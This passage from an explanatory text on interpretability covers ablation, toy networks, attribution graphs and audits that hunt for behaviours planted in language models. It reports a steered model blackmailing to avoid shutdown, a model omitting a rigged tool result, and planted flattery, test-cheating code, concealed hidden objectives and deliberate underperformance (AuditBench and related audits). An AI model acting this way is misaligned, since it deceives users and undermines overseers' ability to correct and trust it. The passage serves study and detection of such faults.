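Ablation can also mislead in the opposite way, by making an important component look as if it does nothing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. Later layers changed their output to compensate, restoring about 70 per cent of the lost score for ablations in the middle of the network.

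Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes removing a head raised the score.

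Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from a rescaling step. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so everything left in it contributes more to the scores. If the other components contributed 4 to the score and the size falls by 5 per cent, they now contribute about 4.2.

A developer who ablates a suspicious component and sees no change should also measure the component's direct contribution to the output. A large direct contribution with a small ablation effect suggests that other components compensated for its removal.

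### Finding a fact and editing it

Developers often want to locate a fault so they can repair it. Hase and colleagues tested whether the place where a fact is found is the right place to edit it, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, an open language model. They located each fact by causal tracing and replaced it with a false one using ROME, which changes the weights of a single layer.

Tracing located many facts outside the layers where people usually apply ROME, but edits to those layers still worked. At layer 6, the standard choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing linked more strongly to that layer (correlation −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

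Tracing could not have predicted much about where edits would work, because ROME achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. When an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. One explanation, from Makelov and colleagues, is that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer holds the fact. A developer who repairs a fault this way should test the model again with other wordings, because the original cause may still be elsewhere in the weights.

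### Two features for green

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from May, describes two features that look almost identical on a display. Both are active in text about the colour green and directly promote words for green. When a model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. But when the prompt asked for green's hex value, the code for the colour on a web page, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

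The difference was visible in their connections to later features. The first connects to features for naming colours, and the second to features for writing colour codes. To test whether such connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features and scored its rankings on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature most, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words that each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, but developers can't rely on a feature's label to predict what suppressing it will do.

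The same researchers tested several features for desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Normally the model refuses. Strengthening one feature made it blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. A developer can learn from this test which feature to watch, but not whether it ever becomes strong enough in ordinary use to cause blackmail.

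A successful intervention supports only the conclusion that the variable matters to that output on the inputs tested. For example, the second green feature matters when the question is about a colour code but not when it is about grass, so a developer who had tried only the grass question would have dismissed it.

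## Why behaviour and activations do not settle the learned computation

An intervention can show that a variable matters to an output, but the learned computation also includes the rules for calculating each variable from the others, for every possible input. The weights specify these rules in full, but nobody can follow billions of multiplications. Developers therefore need a description of the rules that is much shorter than the weights but still accurate.

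Test results and activations are both evidence about the procedure a model has learned, but even together they may not determine it. Networks with one to three hidden units are enough to show why.

### Three networks that measure a distance

Suppose a developer trains a network to compute the distance between two numbers, |a − b|. Training could produce any of these networks, where relu changes negative numbers to zero:

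Network A: relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

Network B: b − a + 2 · relu(a − b)

Network C: relu(a − b) + relu(b − a) + relu(a − 100)

| Inputs a and b | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 4 + 0 = 4 | −4 + 2×4 = 4 | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 |
| 3 and 7 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 + 2×0 = 4 | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 |
| 103 and 3 | 100 + 0 = 100 | −100 + 2×100 = 100 | 100 + 0 + 3 = 103 |

The developer tests every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 100, which makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 tests. All three networks pass every one.

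Tests establish a model's outputs only for the inputs tested. Network C gives the wrong distance whenever a is above 100, and the 3/n bound doesn't cover such inputs because none of the tests resembled them. The activations don't reveal the fault either. C's third unit reads zero on every test, so it looks like a dead neuron, which most developers would consider wasteful but harmless. The fault is visible in the weights, which show that the unit subtracts 100 from a and adds any positive result to the output. Anyone can see this in a network with three units, but in one with billions of weights, a developer would have to know where to look.

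Networks A and B give the same output for every pair of numbers, including fractions and negative numbers, but they calculate it differently. So even knowing a network's output for every possible input isn't enough to determine how it calculates that output. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values give both networks identical scores, as would any better method that used only inputs and outputs.

The difference matters when someone modifies the network. Developers often compress models by storing numbers less precisely, which can cap large activations. Suppose the hidden units can't exceed 50. For inputs of 80 and 10, the correct answer is 70, but network A outputs 50 and network B outputs −70 + 2×50 = 30. For inputs of 10 and 80, A again outputs 50, but B correctly outputs 70 because its only hidden unit is at zero. A developer who knew only that both networks had passed the same tests could not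 have predicted these errors.

Activations give the values of a network's variables but not the rule that links them. Call the two hidden units of network A u and v. On every input, at least one of them is zero, so u + v, the larger of u and v, and the difference between them all equal the output. A complete record of the activations therefore fits all three rules. An intervention that sets both units to 3 can separate the rules, which then give 6, 3 and 0. But no input makes both units positive, so this experiment puts the network into a state it never enters by itself. The weights show that the network adds u and v.

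Several descriptions can fit a network even when its weights are known. We could say that network A "adds up how far each number exceeds the other" or that it "finds the larger number and subtracts the smaller". Both describe the result accurately, but the first is closer to the network's steps. The choice hardly matters for a network this small, but researchers disagree about which description to use for trained networks.

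### Clock arithmetic

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a developer could test them all. The two networks they studied most closely both answered with 100 per cent accuracy and represented the numbers as points on circles. According to Zhong and colleagues, the networks then used different algorithms to add the numbers.

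The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. They add up to 390 degrees, which is 30 degrees past a full turn, the position of 1. To add the angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, which its attention layer can do.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, again the position of 1. The algorithm needs only absolute values, which a network can easily build from ReLU units.

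The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between one number and the next. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. But the extra factor in the Pizza score falls to zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The network makes up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. The Pizza network was right 32.8 per cent of the time with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

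In the network whose attention was held constant, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. These networks are only roughly parallel to networks A and B, because their scores differ even where their answers agree. A tester therefore needs to see the scores to tell the Pizza and Clock networks apart.

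Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. They examined hundreds of trained networks, along with a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped neurons whose activations repeat at the same rate as the input numbers increase, and studied each group as a whole rather than interpreting neurons one at a time. In both published networks, two numbers described more than 99 per cent of the variation in a group's inputs. These numbers formed the same filled disc that one gets by adding two points on a circle. Both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory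 but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

Whether these networks learn the same computation depends largely on how detailed the description has to be. Several of the same researchers argued in an earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, even if their low-level circuits are very different. The algorithm resembles a classical result about remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the same way, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the groups together single out one. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to two programs that use the same search strategy but have different machine code because their programmers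 chose different data structures.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the Clock and the Pizza are a poor example of networks learning one task in two ways. The dispute is still good evidence that access to a network's internals doesn't settle how to interpret them. Both teams had every weight, activation and possible input of a very small network, yet they disagreed about how many procedures such networks learn.

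### A chip with every transistor on record

Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how well such methods work on a system whose procedure is already known in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They simulated the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They recorded the state of every transistor and analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

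In one experiment, they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. These transistors are not devoted to that game, though a researcher who got the same result in a brain might conclude that they were. They form simple components, such as circuits that add two digits, and removing one stops only the games that need that component. The activity of other transistors tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. The methods found real patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip is organised, with small components making up larger ones that fetch and carry out instructions.

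Engineers understand this chip, so the experiment doesn't show that such systems are beyond understanding. They understand it through its wiring diagram and through concepts such as "adder" and "register", which tell them how to divide the chip into parts. Developers of neural networks have the weights, which are equivalent to the wiring diagram, and can run more precise interventions than removing a part, such as patching. But they usually lack such concepts for a network's components, because no engineer designed them.

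### Many explanations of one small network

Even with the right type of concept, a network may have many explanations that pass the usual checks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

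The researchers first looked for circuits, sets of neurons and connections that carry out the task. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, wherever its activations allowed. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

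They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might hold their intermediate results. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the network's output exactly as changing the intermediate result would affect the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who had tried only one of the algorithms would have found apparently perfect causal evidence for it.

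When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates, so a model that does many things may have fewer possible interpretations. But the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

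These counts depend on lenient rules. A circuit qualified if it gave the right answers by itself, even if the full network got most of its result from other neurons. The logic gates also reduce each activation to on or off, which discards its size. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since rejecting an entirely different account for involving one more neuron seems arbitrary.

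They also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for a developer as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions. The explanations of the XOR network give the same predictions for its four ordinary inputs, but may give different ones for what happens if somebody prunes a neuron or trains the network further. A developer who plans to do either needs to know which explanation to rely on.

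### Claude's way of adding

Despite these limits, researchers have recovered parts of learned procedures, even in commercial language models, and some of what they found would have been hard to guess from outputs.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes in parallel. One route estimates the sum roughly, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

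When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method people learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The same features were active when it answered in this conversation, so it had not switched methods. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason for the mismatch. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but it has to develop its own way of doing the sum.

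The school method also gives 95, so a correct answer is no evidence against the model's account. Knowing the real procedure can still help a developer choose tests. Forgetting to carry makes the result ten too low, and only when the last digits add up to ten or more. A faulty rough estimate could make the result ten too high or too low, whether or not there is anything to carry. A developer who knew about the two routes would therefore also test sums such as 41 + 54, which look easy by the school method.

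The model also uses the last-digit step outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of an academic citation. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the step, because the replacement produced the specific error we would expect if it did.

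### A tool result that the model ignored

A second case comes from the tests Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked a simple arithmetic question and told the model to use a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

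The model might have given this reply because it ignored the tool, decided that the tool was wrong, or deliberately concealed the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first read their natural language autoencoder's descriptions, which suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

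Tracing the features that influenced the answer showed that features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both this earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly to the earlier one. This supports the explanation that a result calculated in advance outweighed the tool's. It is weaker evidence about whether the model concealed the discrepancy, because the model could have detected it and left it out for reasons the features don't capture.

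If the earlier result was the cause, the model should report the tool's wrong answer when the sum is too hard to do without the tool. A developer without access to activations could run this test, but would have had less reason to think of it.

### How to build an attribution graph

Both cases relied on attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which works as follows:

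1. Researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the part of each layer that works on token positions separately. It does the same job as that part's neurons but uses features, few of which are active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run the original model on a prompt and record where its attention looked. They then build a replacement model for this prompt, which uses the features but copies the attention pattern.
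3. The features don't reproduce the original activations perfectly. The researchers add the difference back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
4. A program calculates the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on each later feature and on the output scores.
5. The program removes nodes and connections with little influence. The researchers label the remaining features, group similar ones and draw a simplified diagram.
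6. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

Copying the attention pattern makes the fourth step much easier, because the direct effects then simply add up:

effect on a later feature = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

If a feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a later feature has a strength of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. In an ordinary transformer, changing the first feature could also change which tokens the model attends to, so a single number could not describe the effect.

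Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that builds these graphs for open models. According to its documentation, the library also lets developers set features to chosen values and observe the output.

### What the graphs leave out

Because the method copies the attention pattern, it can't explain why the model attended where it did, which is sometimes the most important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed sentences about the opposite of "small", features for opposites influenced the answer "large" mainly by changing the attention pattern, so the graph left out this connection. In the case of the rigged tool, a graph built this way can't show why attention favoured the earlier result.

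The diagrams are also simplified. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used several routes at once on nearly every prompt. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first represented Texas and then Austin, but it also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin. A developer who found only the route through Texas would have a correct but incomplete account of the procedure. This might matter after a repair, because a change that blocks the step through Texas leaves the direct route in place.

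The researchers published selected successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that the work took a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words, while a reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers.

Some of the checks are weaker than they appear. The researchers hold activations at the changed values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer must match the graph. After that layer, the graph's prediction can fail because either the graph or the original model may contain routes that the other lacks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

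A graph also includes only features that are active on its prompt. The third unit of network C would be missing from every graph for numbers up to 100, just as it was invisible on the activation display.

### Taking the weights apart

The main argument for analysing weights instead of activations is that weights exist whether or not an input uses them, so a complete list of their parts has to include the dormant ones.

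Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to make such a list in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They write the network's weights W as a sum of components, each with a value for every weight in the network:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n

Training adjusts the components to meet three requirements: the components must add up to the original weights, only a few of them should be needed to reproduce the output on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A component can span several layers, so the method doesn't depend on each step of the procedure sitting in one neuron or one place.

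For network C, the ideal result would be one component for each hidden unit. The first component is enough when a is larger than b, and the second is enough when b is larger. None of the tests require the third, but it must be included because the components have to add up to the network's weights. A developer who found a component that no test had used would have a reason to examine it.

The method could merge a component that never affects any output during training with another one, since the outputs would be the same either way. Only the preference for simple components works against this. The developer also has no examples that show what a dormant component does, so they have to work it out from the weights. Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and reported that it needed a lot of computation and careful tuning. A large language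 model would also use many of its weights rarely, so a list of unused components could be too long for anyone to check.

### How much of the procedure do developers need?

A developer might object that this standard is too high. The engineers who built the raised-cheek detector found its fault with a few heatmaps, without knowing how the network computed its outputs. If a film recommender makes good suggestions, few people need to know its algorithm.

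*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) offers a way to decide when the procedure matters. Its framework comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who argued that several kinds of question about an information-processing system need separate answers. The questions are what the system does (which outputs it gives for which inputs), why this is appropriate (which facts about the world the outputs track), how it gets from input to output, and where in the system each step happens. A complete answer to one question may not answer the others. For example, Networks A and B have the same "what" and "why" but a different "how".

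Zednik matches these questions to the roles that Tomsett and colleagues distinguished. A bank clerk who enters loan applications mainly needs to know what the system does. An applicant or a regulator wants to know why it gave a certain result, for example whether it treats a foreign birthplace as a risk. Developers ask both questions too, and Zednik notes that a heatmap can show them which behaviour to change. To change it, they normally need to know how the system works, because they have to alter the variables between input and output.

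This fits the example of networks A and B above, whose difference became important only when somebody compressed them. It also explains part of the disagreement about clock arithmetic, since an abstract strategy and a detailed circuit can both correctly describe how a network does the sums, at different levels of detail. A developer may need only the strategy to predict which sums the network will get wrong, but needs the circuit to remove neurons.

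Zednik's scheme helps less with inputs that nobody has thought of, which are the main concern of Kästner and Crook (2024) in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers choose a separate explanation method for each situation. They think even many such explanations don't show how a system is organised as a whole, which people need to understand to anticipate how it will behave in new situations. They accept that systems with little at stake need less explanation.

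Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. They argue that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. A heatmap that highlights the label shows what the model responded to, but not why a written word can outweigh the object. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other labels.

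The example is persuasive, but it supports a more modest conclusion than Kästner and Crook's. One fact about one type of neuron was enough to explain the mistake without understanding CLIP as a whole. Similarly, the developer of network C would need to know only that one unit switches on above 100, not how the network subtracts. Partial knowledge is enough if something directs the developer to the right part, such as a failed test, a strange reply or a planned change to the model. The fault in network C produces no such sign until someone enters a number above 100, and Kästner and Crook's case for a broad search of the model's internals is much stronger for faults of this kind.

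## Which methods find faults planted in models

A broad search of a model's internals is worth the effort only if it finds faults that tests miss. This is hard to check on ordinary models, because nobody has a full list of their faults. An investigator who reports five faults may have missed many others, and some of the five may not be real. Researchers therefore train a known defect into a model, keep it secret from the investigators, and count how many investigators find it with each set of tools.

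Planted faults allow the fairest comparison of testing and inspection, because the people who planted a fault know what it is without relying on either method. If researchers also include models without planted faults, they can count false alarms.

Software engineers have long planted bugs in programs to estimate how many others remain:

other faults in total ≈ other faults found × planted faults ÷ planted faults found

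If testers find 20 of 25 planted bugs and 8 that were already there, the program probably had about 8 × 25 ÷ 20 = 10 bugs to begin with, two of them still undiscovered. The estimate assumes that planted bugs are as hard to find as the original ones, which is doubtful in neural networks. A defect planted through a short extra round of training may leave clearer traces than one that built up gradually, and developers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

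### People with heatmaps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions, and heatmaps from one of three attribution methods. They rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend the model for sale. One model was sound, and the others each had a planted bug, such as wrong labels in the training data or a background that revealed the correct label.

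The testers rejected the model with the wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, but overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong, which a simple accuracy test would also reveal. They were unsure about the model with the background bug, where the heatmaps should have mattered more. Most testers noticed that the wrong part of the picture stood out, yet some still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 for both this model and the sound one.

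An explanation of a model's output can be more useful to someone who already suspects a particular fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told one group which shortcuts a model might have learned and told the other group nothing. The explanations were heatmaps, scores for how strongly the output depended on a named concept, and lists of the most influential training examples. None of these helped the unwarned group detect the shortcut. Only the concept scores helped the warned group, and only when the shortcut was visible in the picture.

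A user has to name a concept to get a concept score. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of its X-rays can test for the tag, but one who doesn't suspect it won't know to test for it. A heatmap doesn't require the user to name a concept, but it can highlight a tag only in a picture that contains one. The researchers also compared heatmaps by computer. The maps didn't reliably distinguish faulty models from sound ones on pictures without the shortcut, and they sometimes made a sound model appear to rely on the shortcut when it was present. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common way to score explanation methods on this task.

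Professionals have this problem too. In 2020, another group of researchers watched 11 data scientists use two interpretability tools, one of them SHAP, and surveyed 197 data scientists. They tended to trust the tools too much and misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) asked 21 participants, two thirds of them computer science students, whether a model of California house prices worked as intended. In the faulty version, Weber had replaced some of the income figures and swapped the names of two inputs, longitude and number of households. Only two participants found one of the faults with SHAP, and one found a fault with LIME. On average, participants still reported that they understood the model and had confidence in it.

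The trial was small and had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether SHAP and LIME helped or hindered. The swapped names left a clue, because latitude still had a high score while "longitude" had a low one. But participants had to think about what the inputs meant to notice this was odd, whereas a highlighted mouth is much more obviously wrong in a detector of raised cheeks.

### AuditBench

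People audit models slowly, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the investigator instead, which allowed thousands of audits.

Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents that described it.

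At first, many models described their behaviour when asked. In Sheshadri and colleagues' first report, from March 2026, the document-trained models did so on about 51 per cent of prompts and the conversation-trained ones on 9 per cent. The researchers therefore trained all the models to conceal their behaviour, half of them with a stronger method that also penalised replies that revealed it.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made up to ten guesses, and a judge model counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The investigator audited each of the 56 models 16 times in each set-up, for a total of 11,648 audits.

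Three of the black-box tools change how the model produces text. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues plain text without chat formatting. Each of these tools also had an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the investigator received all the results. A fourth black-box tool supplied summaries of conversations from Petri. The five white-box tools were autoencoder features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering.

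| Investigator's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference for conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for models with the stronger concealment training.

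Assisted text completion, one of the best black-box tools, succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits of models trained on documents. But for models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and the average success rate was 22.2 per cent.

Results also varied greatly by behaviour. One planted behaviour was expressing scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. Autoencoder features about AI governance led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and it found the behaviour in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with assisted prefilling or text completion.

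No white-box tool helped with the model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Assisted user sampling found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with the weaker concealment training. When the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared the model's responses to people from different laboratories.

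### Why good evidence did not always help

The investigator often failed even when it had a tool that could supply useful evidence. Sometimes it didn't use the tool. For example, it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often and frequently followed up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, its successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 on a model that withholds information to protect animals.

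The investigator also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces the expected answers only for the given test cases. The autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving the model an impossible problem. It made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence when Petri's summaries described a model that becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, which the investigator took for flattery.

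AuditBench is strong evidence about how well these tools work for this investigator, but weaker evidence about inspection in general, because the autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools always ran on the same 50 generic prompts. The investigator couldn't apply them to a conversation of its choice. If a behaviour appears only with users from Anthropic, activations from generic prompts may contain no trace of it.

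The way the researchers planted the faults probably also helped the black-box tools. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it continues a plain text. Natural faults usually don't come from such documents. The planting may have helped inspection too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. Every model also had a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses weren't penalised, so the success rates don't measure false alarms.

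Because of an error in the data for the stronger concealment training, some models added an invented user reply after their own. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. This is why the success rate for chat alone is 35.5 per cent here and about 37 per cent in their first report.

### Audits in which internals helped

In AuditBench, the investigator only had to identify a behaviour. Some audits also require finding its cause, which a model's replies may not reveal. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a language model. In another exercise that year, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

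Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to audit a version of the model from Marks and colleagues' exercise. The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The study lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an investigator had to find that the model was acting on reward models' supposed preferences, not just that it showed a particular behavior such as adding chocolate to recipes.

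Bricken and colleagues had earlier built automated investigators that succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data didn't include the invented documents. This suggests that the successful autoencoder helped partly by letting the investigators search for incriminating text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their natural language autoencoder only on general text. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find the root cause using the autoencoder's descriptions and ordinary conversation with the model, without seeing any of the model's training data. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, generated descriptions across the reply, and found that they mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders trained on general text had features for chocolate in recipes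 but none for reward-model bias, and they didn't reliably help the investigator.

This is good evidence that activations can reveal a cause that the model conceals, but it comes from one model with one planted objective. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. A developer who doesn't know the hidden objective can't tell in advance which layer to use.

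The rules also favoured inspection. A successful report had to show that the model knew of its habits as a documented phenomenon, which is much easier to show from activations or training data than from the replies of a model trained to conceal it. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the investigator found. They also didn't help when the investigator could search the data containing the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found those documents almost at once.

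White-box access can also extend a behavioural test. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested language models for bias in simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The usual invariance test swaps words such as "he" and "she". But a model may also infer gender from a person's job or interests, which this test leaves unchanged. Cyberey and colleagues instead removed explicit signs of gender from the text and changed the activation h along a direction v that represents gender:

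h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, ρ is the component of h along v̂, and λ is a number between −1 and 1. If h is (3, 4) and v is (2, 0), the first step leaves (0, 4). Setting λ to 1 then gives (2, 4), and setting it to −1 gives (−2, 4). If the model grants a loan in one case and refuses it in the other, its decision is sensitive to this direction.

The method consistently indicated substantial dependence on protected attributes, even where changing words suggested little or no bias. This result needs other support because nobody had planted these biases, so there was no known answer to check it against, and because steering can trigger computation that never happens on ordinary inputs. The best support comes from a different way of altering the text, which revealed bias that the usual word changes had missed. The white-box method was therefore useful for detecting a problem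 that a better behavioural test could confirm.

### Flawed clinical models

Clinical prediction models are much easier to test than chatbots because they have few inputs. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. Four rules determine the right answer. For example, a physicist has to examine any request in which the dose across the tumour is higher than the upper limit given in the same request.

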